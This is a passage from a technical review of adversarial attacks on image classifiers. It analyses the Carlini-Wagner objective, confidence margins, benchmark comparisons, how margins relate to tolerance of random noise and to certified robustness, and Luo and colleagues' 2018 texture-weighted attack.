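The simplified case above shows the effect of $c$. At distance $d$ the attack minimises $d^2 + c \cdot \max(10 - 5d,\, 0)$. If $c$ is 0.5, the minimum is at $d = 1.25$, where the target still trails by 3.75 logits. If $c$ is 0.8 or more, the minimum is at $d = 2$, on the boundary. Raising $c$ further does not move the minimum, so any large enough constant would work if networks were linear.

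On real networks, a large constant $c$ makes the first steps greedy and the result worse. With the logit-margin objective on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but at greater distances. The attack therefore uses a modified binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best found with any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%. To avoid poor local minima, the attack also starts from several random points near the original image. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts reduce distortion by up to 10%.

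### What rounding does to the smallest perturbations

Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous pixel values and then round to whole levels. They write that rounding will "slightly degrade" an adversarial example, and that they cannot ignore the effect because their changes are so small. They note that rounding rarely affects the success rate of a gradient-sign attack that changes values by 10%. To restore an example's quality when needed, they run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. The search never failed, but they don't report how many examples needed it.

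The reported distances suggest where the problem is worst. The table converts the mean L2 distance into the root-mean-square change per value, in levels out of 255.

| Dataset and target | Values per image | Mean L2 | Change per value (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 784 | 1.76 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 3,072 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, random target | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
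| ImageNet, untargeted | 268,203 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Rounding can shift a value by up to half a level. That is trivial on MNIST, but on ImageNet the typical change an attack makes is smaller than half a level. If an attack spread an L2 distance of 0.96 evenly over the image, rounding would restore the original photograph exactly. The perturbation can survive only if it is concentrated in fewer values, and at that distance an attack can change at most about 60,000 of the 268,203 values by one whole level.

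The repair works because the attacker knows how the file will be rounded and can check the label afterwards. The attacker cannot correct an example this way for noise that has not been added yet.

### The confidence parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner's final version of $f$ lets the attacker ask for a lead:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, so the inner difference is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The function keeps falling after the label flips and becomes flat only when the margin reaches $\kappa$, so the kink has moved from the decision boundary to the surface where the margin is exactly $\kappa$. The attack now searches for the smallest distance that reaches that margin. In the simplified case, $\kappa = 5$ moves the solution from 2 units away to 3.

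The default, $\kappa = 0$, gives the minimum-distance attack. Carlini and Wagner describe control over confidence as a side benefit of the formula. They raised $\kappa$ to make examples that also fooled a separately trained network, not to make examples tolerate noise.

The search over $c$ must accept only examples whose margin has reached $\kappa$. If it accepted any example with the target label, in the simplified case it would settle on $c = 0.8$ and a margin of 0, as if $\kappa$ had never been set.

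Adding a required margin $\kappa$ to a minimum-distance attack combines the problems of keeping the distortion small and making the margin wide. A fixed-budget attack fixes the distance and finds the widest margin, while an attack with $\kappa$ fixes the margin and finds the shortest distance. In the simplified case, a budget of 3 and a $\kappa$ of 5 lead to the same image. Across a set of photographs, a fixed budget gives every image about the same distortion but uneven margins. A fixed $\kappa$ evens out the margins but distorts harder images more.

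The effect of a given $\kappa$ depends on the scale of a network's logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every label and decision boundary unchanged but makes every margin ten times as large. Carlini and Wagner encountered this problem with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant and then removes the division. The average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one, so a $\kappa$ of 20 would be a large margin on the ordinary network but a small one on the distilled network.

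### Gradient sign and saliency maps

The iterative gradient-sign attack is the many-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues used for their printed photographs. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss for the target class and moves every pixel value by a fixed small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. It then clips the total change to each value to at most $\varepsilon$. The attack doesn't check the predicted label, so it keeps lowering the loss after the label has flipped, until it runs out of steps. To compare it with their own L-infinity attack, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which it succeeded, which turns it into a minimum-distance attack. With the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, it found closer adversarial examples than their attack did, at an average distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, but their attack found closer ones in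 most other comparisons.

The saliency-map attack, JSMA, works in the L0 norm, changing a few pixels by a large amount. For each pair of pixels, it uses gradients to estimate how much changing both would raise the target's logit and how much it would raise the sum of all the other logits. Among pairs that raise the first and lower the second, it picks the one with the largest product of the sizes of the two effects. It repeats this until the label changes or it has altered too many pixels. Like a margin objective, JSMA favors lowering the other classes, but it gives no extra weight to the strongest rival. Carlini and Wagner point out that it will reject a change that raises the target by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. Searching over pairs also takes too much computation for large images, since an ImageNet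 photograph has about $2^{36}$ pairs of values.

### Which attack suits a security test

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to early work by Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying why networks are unstable and naturally measured instability by the smallest change that causes an error. A real attacker who may change an image up to some limit has no reason to stop short of that limit and will try to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend a fixed-budget attack that maximises the target's score minus the strongest rival's, which is the logit margin when the scores are logits. The tester repeats this attack at increasing limits and plots the classifier's accuracy against the limit, which gives what they call a security evaluation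 curve.

Their example is the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which recognises 28 household objects. One version of the classifier rejected images whose internal features lay far from anything in the training data. This defence worked only against small perturbations. With larger ones, an altered photograph of a laundry detergent still looked like a detergent, but its internal features matched those of the target class, so the defence did not reject it. A tester who tried only the smallest perturbations would have overrated the defence.

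They concede that minimum-distance attacks suit sensitivity analysis, the study of how small a change can alter a label, but this understates the case for these attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that sorting the distances found for each image gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size from a single run. Suppose the nearest errors for five images are at distances of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0. Then 40% of the images are vulnerable at a limit of 1, and 80% at a limit of 2. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each limit, or search for the right limit image by image.

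This answers part of Biggio and Roli's objection that a tester learns only about an average level of perturbation from minimally perturbed examples. The objection holds for a single average or median, but the sorted distances contain as much information about label changes as Biggio and Roli's curve does. Their curve does not give a guarantee, although they write as if it did; when an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded.

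The remaining difference is what happens after the label changes. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends minimum-norm examples for plotting error against perturbation size. But he observes that when a defender rejects predictions below a confidence threshold, an attacker prefers the more confident of two adversarial examples. An example on the boundary has a top probability of at most 0.5, so it fails against any higher threshold. Random noise is a similar obstacle, and minimum distances do not show which examples would survive it.

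### Newer minimum-distance attacks

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack ran untargeted, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-distance attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded.

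The score is based on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found, and uses these distances to draw the curve of a hypothetical best attack. An attack's score is the area above its own curve as a percentage of the area above the best attack's curve. An attack that always found the smallest known distance would score 100. The table gives selected scores for CIFAR-10.

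| Attack | Norm | Designed for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | L0 | minimum distance | 98.4 |
| DDN | L2 | minimum distance | 92.9 |
| APGD | L2 | fixed budget | 92.9 |
| APGD, several target classes | L-infinity | fixed budget | 97.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, weakest version | L-infinity | minimum distance | 62.5 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | L2 | minimum distance | 40.6 |
| DeepFool, ART version | L2 | minimum distance | 32.3 |

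DDN tightens its distance limit slightly whenever the image is misclassified and loosens it otherwise, so it moves back and forth across the boundary. APGD descends from the iterative gradient-sign attack and adjusts its own step size. Its tie with DDN is consistent with the gradient-sign attack's result in Carlini and Wagner's test. When combined with a search over the distance limit, a good fixed-budget attack finds the nearest misclassified images about as well as an attack designed to minimize distance.

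Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its length does not determine the step size, and most reduce the step size as they run. Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between versions of the same attack. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, one library's APGD scored 95.9, while the original code scored 36.2. The most likely reason is that the original used cross-entropy, while the library used a rescaled logit margin.

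Some of the benchmark's authors also designed σ-zero, but this matters little because σ-zero leads the next L0 attack on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin, 98.4 to 85.3. The benchmark also limits each attack to 2,000 passes, far fewer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's designers allowed it.

This benchmark scores each attack on the closest adversarial example it finds, even if the attack later finds one with a wider margin farther from the original input. A high score therefore doesn't indicate noise tolerance.

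## Why a wide margin resists random noise, and when it does not

Random noise usually moves an image much farther than an attack does, but little of that movement is towards any particular decision boundary. An adversarial example's tolerance to noise therefore depends mainly on how far it lies inside the target class. If the logits are linear functions of the pixels, the margin determines that distance exactly. In a real network, the margin is a rougher guide, and an example with a wide margin can still be fragile.

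### A linear classifier under Gaussian noise

Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ lists the weights for class $i$. The target's margin over one rival $j$ is $m_j = z_t - z_j$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes this margin by a weighted sum of the random amounts it adds to the pixels, with weights $w_t - w_j$. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. This one has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|w_t - w_j\|$, where the bars denote L2 length. The rival overtakes the target when the change falls below $-m_j$, which happens with probability

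$$\Phi\left(\frac{-m_j}{\sigma\|w_t - w_j\|}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r_j}{\sigma}\right), \qquad r_j = \frac{m_j}{\|w_t - w_j\|}$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The margin can fall by at most $\|w_t - w_j\|$ per unit of distance, so $r_j$ is the distance from the image to the boundary with class $j$.

With a margin of 2, a weight difference of length 4 and σ = 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 away, or two standard deviations, and the noise flips the label 2.3% of the time. An exact minimum-distance attack leaves its images at a margin of 0, where the noise flips the label half the time. The table uses the same weights and varies the margin and the noise.

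| Margin | Distance to boundary | Flip rate, σ = 0.25 | Flip rate, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Doubling the noise requires doubling the margin to keep the same flip rate. The number of input values does not appear in the formula, although it strongly affects the length of the noise vector. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, which puts its boundary about 0.23 from the clean input. With three input values, a typical noise vector has length 0.17. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary, but the error rate is still 1%.

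### More than one rival

A label survives only if the target stays ahead of every rival. The chance that at least one of them overtakes it is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound:

$$P(\text{flip}) \le \sum_{j \neq t} \Phi\left(-\frac{r_j}{\sigma}\right)$$

The probability of a flip is also at least as large as the largest term in the sum. If the example above had a second rival that trailed the target by 2.2 logits, with a weight difference of the same length, that rival alone would flip the label 1.4% of the time, and the upper limit would rise from 2.3% to 3.7%.

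As in the DeepFool example, the strongest rival by logit need not be the nearest. Suppose the second rival trails by 3 logits, but its weight difference has length 8. It is only 0.375 away, so noise flips the label to it 6.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the strongest rival. If an attack widened the margin from 2 to 3 only by pushing the strongest rival down, the total chance of a flip would still be at least 6.7%. The logit margin would be 50% wider, but the example would be hardly more tolerant of noise.

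The union bound becomes loose when there are many classes. If each of 999 rivals is two standard deviations away, the bound is about 23, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. At four standard deviations it is 3.2%. The true rate is lower because the flips overlap. Noise that lowers the target's logit brings all the rivals closer at once.

### Random directions and the square root of the dimension

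Random noise can be much longer than the shortest distance to the boundary, $r$, without crossing it, because a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat and a direction makes an angle θ with that path, the boundary is $r/\cos\theta$ away in that direction. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine for a random direction typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the boundary is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far away as it is along the shortest path, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a result of this kind for linear classifiers with two classes.

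*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the analysis of random noise to many classes, curved boundaries, and a mixture of random and worst-case noise. In the mixed case, the attacker searches a random $k$-dimensional subspace for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. That perturbation is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full $d$-dimensional space. Setting $k = 1$ gives random noise, and $k = d$ gives the worst case. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the worst-case one.

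This agrees with the flip-rate formula, which gives a flip rate of 15.9% when the noise's standard deviation σ equals the distance to the boundary. The noise then has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times that distance. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 image 0.1 farther inside the target class, straight away from the boundary, the image tolerates noise vectors about 5.5 longer.

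The theorem holds up to constant factors. For a single random direction, with the failure parameter at 0.05, the formulas give a crossing distance between 0.31 and 33 times $\sqrt{d}\,r$. The upper figure has to be large because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. For subspaces of 250 or more dimensions, the squares of the constant factors lie between 0.8 and 1.3.

For curved boundaries, the proof also requires that the boundary bend very little. Fawzi and colleagues measure bending by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. A smaller ball means a sharper bend, and the condition must hold where the boundary with each nearby class bends most sharply. For a single random direction, with 160,000 input values and the same failure parameter, the ball's radius would have to be roughly 900 million times the image's distance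 from the boundary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still follow the rule.

Their experiments covered two small networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones on ImageNet, with 1,000 random images for each. The ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from the full space down to 1% of its dimensions. On ImageNet, 1% is about 1,600 dimensions, so these averages do not test single random directions. Two-dimensional slices of the boundary looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met. The estimated bending satisfied the theorem's condition for a subspace with a thousandth of the dimensions, but that is still far from a single random direction.

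Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested random noise itself. They drew it uniformly from a ball of radius ρ and proved that, near a flat boundary at distance $r$, it crosses with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

If the decision boundary were flat, a random perturbation up to ten times as long as the attack would have at most about a one in ten million chance of changing a CIFAR-10 image's label. Across 2,000 random perturbations of each image that a gradient attack could get misclassified, at most one image in 5,000 would then change label at least once. In the median two-class problem, 41% of the images did, falling to 2.6% when the noise was at most five times as long as the attack. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 2.5% of images changed label, even with noise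 up to ten times as long.

Boundaries that bend towards the images would explain the CIFAR-10 result, but so would an attack that overestimated the distance to the boundary by about 60%, which is plausible for a simple gradient attack.

Ford and colleagues compared the flip-rate formula with real networks more directly. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were mislabelled, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. In most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction of 2.33σ. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were farther away than predicted. All these experiments started from natural images, though, and an adversarial example sits on the other side of the boundary, where the same bend has the opposite effect.

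The shape of the noise matters too. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, allow the noise in different pixels to be correlated. If Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, scaled so that the total variance is 1, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ becomes

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|}$$

where $w$ is the direction to which the classifier responds. For independent noise this is $\sqrt{d}$ again. If all the noise falls in 1% of the dimensions and $w$ lies within them, the factor is ten times smaller. A margin that protects against independent pixel noise may therefore fail against a disturbance that concentrates on the patterns the classifier uses.

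### A wide margin is not the same as a distant boundary

Luo and colleagues offer only an intuition for why a wide probability gap should make an example robust. The linear case partly supports it, since a wider margin always means a more distant boundary when the weight difference is fixed. But the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the slope, and the slope can change from one image to the next. An example with a margin of 6 and a slope of 24 is 0.25 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 2 and a slope of 4 is 0.5 away. Under noise with σ = 0.25, the first flips 15.9% of the time and the second 2.3%.

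The scale of the logits matters here, as it did for κ. Multiplying every logit by 10 widens the margin of 2 to 20 without moving the boundary, so the flip rate stays at 2.3%. With two classes, the probability gap still rises from 0.76 to almost exactly 1. A probability gap of 0.99 on one network may therefore mean less noise tolerance than a gap of 0.5 on another.

Within one network, the scale is the same for every image, so the question is whether the logit margin ranks images correctly. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "margin" alone to mean distance in pixel space, as distinct from the logit margin. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if its logit margins put images in the same order as their distances to the boundary. It measures this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares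 the two orders pair by pair and equals 1 when they match perfectly. If three images have logit margins of 2, 4 and 6 and distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

High-confidence adversarial examples resist disturbance better in practice. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) reports tests in which most defences that perturb the network's arithmetic corrected fewer than 20% of such examples.

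### Curvature and the average margin

In a linear classifier, noise spreads the margin out but leaves its average unchanged, because a push in one direction cancels the opposite push. If the margin bends, the two no longer cancel. To a first approximation, the average over noisy copies is

$$E[m(x+\varepsilon)] \approx m(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x_i^2}$$

where ε is the noise and the sum adds up the margin's second derivatives over all the pixel values. Each term may be tiny, but there are $d$ of them.

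In the earlier example, the margin is 2, the slope is 4 and σ = 0.25. If the image has 3,072 values and the margin's second derivative averages −0.02 across them, a typical noise step in one value changes the margin by less than 0.001 through curvature. Across all the values, curvature lowers the average margin by 1.92, from 2 to 0.08, and raises the flip rate from 2.3% to about 47%. The boundary has a radius of curvature of 200, which is 400 times the image's distance from it, so it would look flat in almost any plot. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but noise that crosses the creases shifts the average in the same way.

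Bending of the boundary can also help, depending on its direction. According to *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few, with a bias towards negative curvature, meaning that it bends away from the natural image. The boundary then wraps partly around an adversarial example just across it, so noise should return the example to its original class more often than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. *The Odds are Odd* measured a drift towards the original class in the logits of adversarial examples under noise.

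In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature in CIFAR-10 networks with a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. They found curvature of both signs at every boundary point, and the average was more often negative in ordinarily trained networks. Boundaries between a test image and an adversarial example were more curved than those between two test images, so the flat formula is least reliable where adversarial examples lie. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, and training method mattered more than architecture.

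### A guaranteed safe distance

A limit on the slope turns a margin into a guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, consider all images within a radius $R$ of $x$. Let $L_j$ be the steepest slope of $z_t - z_j$ anywhere in that region. For the label to change to $j$, the margin $m_j$ has to fall to zero, and it can fall by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

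$$\min\left\{\min_{j \neq t}\frac{m_j}{L_j},\; R\right\}$$

The Lipschitz constant $L_j$ limits how fast a function can change. A larger $R$ allows a guarantee over a longer distance but may include steeper slopes, so the theorem uses the $R$ that gives the best result. For linear classifiers, the slopes are constant and the bound equals the true distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same minimum over rivals, so a rival with a steep slope can determine the bound even when it is not the strongest.

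Some methods instead use one constant for the whole network. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) requires a margin above $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ for safety within distance $c$, where $L$ limits how fast the whole list of logits can change. The $\sqrt{2}$ arises because the margin is the difference between two logits, which can move in opposite directions. A single constant is convenient, but it has to cover the steepest places in the input space, which are often the transitions between classes. Hein and Andriushchenko's local limits were up to eight times smaller. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents the margin bound as the basic certificate of this type.

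The same limit also constrains the attacker. If the target starts 10 logits behind, as in the earlier case, and the slope never exceeds 5, an attack with a budget of 3 units can finish at most 5 logits ahead. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this reasoning to detect adversarial examples by their small margins.

The guarantee is far too cautious for random noise. A margin of 2 and a slope limit of 4 guarantee that no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes the label. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9, or 28 times the guaranteed distance, yet in the linear case it flips only 2.3% of labels. To keep typical noise within the guaranteed distance, σ would have to be about 0.009.

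A sharper limit follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that Ford and colleagues apply to networks. For a set of errors with a given probability under noise, the inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from the nearest error, and a flat boundary gives the greatest distance. Let $M$ be the median margin over the noisy copies of an image, and let $L$ limit the margin's slope everywhere. At least half the copies have a margin of $M$ or more, so they are at least $M/L$ from any flip. If $M$ is positive, it follows that

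$$P(\text{flip}) \le \Phi\left(-\frac{M}{\sigma L}\right)$$

This has the same form as the linear formula and again does not depend on the number of pixels, but it uses the median margin under noise instead of the margin at the image itself. The two margins are equal in a linear classifier. In the curved example above, the image's own margin is 2 and the median is close to 0.08, so the limit is about 47%, not 2.3%.

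### Class frequencies under noise

A different probability gap does come with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one, the base network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs each through the base network and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most frequent label, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label then cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 length below

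$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. In the first linear example, 97.7% of noisy copies keep the label and 2.3% lose it. These convert to 2 and −2, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.5, exactly the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula recovers the true distance for any two-class linear classifier.

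The probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are frequencies over many noisy images, while softmax probabilities come from one pass on one image. The two invented images below, both at σ = 0.25, show how much these probabilities can differ.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability, target and strongest rival | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.30 |
| Probability gap | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Share of noisy copies, target and runner-up | 55% and 45% | 97.7% and 2.3% |
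| Certified radius | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The logits could change steeply around image A and hardly at all around image B. An attack that maximised the probability gap would select A, even though almost half of A's noisy copies lose the target label.

Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the base network, and their radius is the largest anyone can certify from the two frequencies alone. Any longer perturbation would change the smoothed label for some base classifier with the same frequencies, and the worst case is a linear classifier. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a perturbation shorter than $R$ may still change the base network's label. Without a limit on the slope, the softmax gap guarantees nothing about either classifier at any other image.

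Even without the radius, $p_A$ is useful for measuring noise tolerance. If the most frequent label is the target class, $p_A$ is the probability that the adversarial example keeps that label under Gaussian noise of strength σ. The attacker can only estimate this probability by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all keep the label, the largest radius the attacker can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 1.5σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies. With that many copies, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on ResNet-50.

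## The 2018 noise-tolerance attack, step by step

The attack that Luo and colleagues published in 2018 widens the probability gap between the target class and its strongest rival at the adversarial example itself. It relies on a wide gap to absorb later disturbances, and uses none of the many noisy copies needed to estimate how often an example keeps its label under noise. Luo and colleagues took this approach because physical-world transformations are uncertain and hard to model, so an attacker cannot prepare for each one. Two earlier physical-world attacks, one using eyeglasses against face recognition and one using altered road signs, each suited a single application.

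### The optimisation problem

Let $X$ be the original image, $X^*$ the altered one and $\text{Gap}(X^*)$ its probability gap. The attack tries to solve

$$\text{maximise } \text{Gap}(X^*) \quad \text{subject to } D(X^*, X) \le D_{max}$$

The attack has a fixed budget $D_{max}$, measured with a distance $D$ that is meant to reflect what people notice, rather than with one of the usual norms. The user chooses $D_{max}$ by judging how much the images can change without people noticing. The attack smooths the maximum over rivals with log-sum-exp so that it can compute a gradient.

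The two ship pictures described earlier show why the gap matters. Dog, the strongest rival, had a starting probability of 0.12 in one and 0.34 in the other, so the logit margins were 1.61 and 0.57. JPEG compression reduced the first margin by 1.03 and the second by 0.94. Because the losses were almost equal, only the picture with the wider starting margin kept its label.

### A distance weighted by texture

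People notice a small change more easily on a smooth surface than on a busy one, an effect called contrast masking. Luo and colleagues demonstrate it by changing ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount in two places. The changes are hard to see on a cluttered desk but easy to see on a plain black bag.

To measure how busy the surroundings of a pixel are, they take the pixel and its eight neighbours and calculate the standard deviation of the nine values, $SD(x_i)$. The pixel's sensitivity is the inverse, $1/SD(x_i)$. The distance multiplies the change to each pixel by its sensitivity and adds up the results:

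$$D(X^*, X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \cdot \frac{1}{SD(x_i)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$ and $N$ is the number of pixels. The made-up example below compares two greyscale pixels, each at the centre of its own patch.

| | Smooth patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| The nine values | five of 0.52, four of 0.48 | five of 0.70, four of 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.20 |
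| Sensitivity | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of changing the centre pixel by 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Changing both pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 5.5, nearly all of it from the smooth patch. An L2 or L-infinity distance would weight both pixels equally.

The standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so every pixel's sensitivity is at least 2. The experiments use a limit of 70, so the changes can add up to at most 35 across the whole image, and to far less if they fall in smooth areas.

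Because $D$ is a sum, limiting it does not separately limit the change to each pixel. If the centre pixel of a textured patch like the one above had a value of 0.3, turning it pure white would add only 3.5 to $D$, a twentieth of the limit, although many people would probably notice the white dot.

### Choosing which pixels to change

Even if every change has the same size, trying all possible sets of pixels is hopeless. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pixels out of 100, and about $10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Luo and colleagues avoid the search by scoring each pixel separately. The score, which they call perturbation priority, is

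$$\text{priority}(x_i) = \frac{\nabla_{x_i}\text{Gap}(X^*)}{1/SD(x_i)} = \nabla_{x_i}\text{Gap}(X^*) \cdot SD(x_i)$$

The gradient in the numerator estimates how fast the gap widens as the pixel changes, and the sensitivity in the denominator measures how much that change adds to the distance. Priority is therefore the gain in the gap per unit of distance.

Suppose the gap has a gradient of 0.5 at the smooth pixel above and 0.1 at the textured one. The smooth pixel affects the gap five times as strongly, but its priority is only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, while the textured pixel's is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. One unit of distance allows a change of 0.02 at the smooth pixel, which widens the gap by 0.01, or a change of 0.2 at the textured pixel, which widens it by 0.02.

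The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the priority of every pixel from the gradient at the current image.
2. Sort the pixels by priority.
3. Change the top 20 by 0.01 each.
4. Recalculate the distance from the original, and return to step 1 if it is still below $D_{max}$.

A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, so rounding to whole levels cannot erase it. The attack also needs little computation. If no pixel reverses direction, each round's twenty changes of 0.01 add at least 0.4 to the distance, so a limit of 70 allows at most 175 rounds. It allows about 70 rounds if the pixels lie in patches with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each round needs one gradient, whereas Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 200,000 optimisation steps per image when they compared objectives.

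The choice of distance also shapes the perturbation. If the gradient never changed, the attack would use its budget best by pushing the highest-priority pixel as far as it can go, then the next, and so on. Recalculating the gradient and moving 20 pixels at a time spreads the changes more widely, but the attack still tends to make larger changes to fewer pixels than a gradient-sign attack does, since that changes nearly every pixel slightly.

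### What the printed algorithm leaves open

The paper's algorithm perturbs the selected pixels "with magnitude δ" but does not specify whether to raise or lower them, so implementing it requires guesswork. If the attack ranks pixels by the signed gradient and always adds 0.01, it can only brighten the image. A pixel with a gradient of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would then rank near the bottom with a priority of −0.08, although darkening it would widen the gap four times as fast as brightening the textured pixel in the example. The distance formula contains no absolute value, so a darkened pixel would subtract from the total and allow more changes elsewhere. The natural fix is to use absolute values in both formulas and move each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign. Luo and colleagues may well have done this, but an implementation that only brightens pixels would be a weaker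 attack.

Perfectly flat patches are another problem because their standard deviation is zero, which makes the sensitivity infinite. Images of handwritten digits are mostly flat black background, and the iterative gradient-sign attack changes almost every pixel, so its distance on MNIST should be infinite or close to it. The reported mean is 65.23. The code must therefore have skipped such pixels, added a small constant to the standard deviation or done something similar, but the paper does not describe the rule. Any constant would matter, because it would determine how much a change adds to the distance in the places where people notice changes most.

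It is also unclear whether sensitivity refers to the original image or to the current, partly altered one. In one of the paper's two versions, each round ends by replacing $X$ with $X^*$, but the conference version, published at AAAI in 2018, does not have this line. Taken literally, the extra line would reset the distance to zero after every round, and the loop would never stop. If the attack recalculated sensitivity from the altered image, its own changes could also lower the sensitivity of flat areas. Changing one pixel of a flat patch by 0.3 raises the patch's standard deviation from 0 to 0.094, after which each further unit of change there adds a finite 10.6 to the distance.

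Some smaller points are also missing:

- The list of inputs contains neither the target class nor the smoothing constant $k$, and the experiments do not report $k$.
- The algorithm does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1.
- For colour images, the paper does not say whether a pixel's three values count as one unit or three.
- The loop checks the distance before each round, so the final image can slightly exceed the limit.
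- The loop never checks the label, so it can return an image that has not reached the target class.

### Distance needed to reach the target label

Luo and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Each had four convolutional layers, two pooling layers and two fully connected layers. They reached accuracies of 99.18% on MNIST and 84.21% on CIFAR-10. The baselines were L-BFGS, the iterative gradient-sign attack and JSMA.

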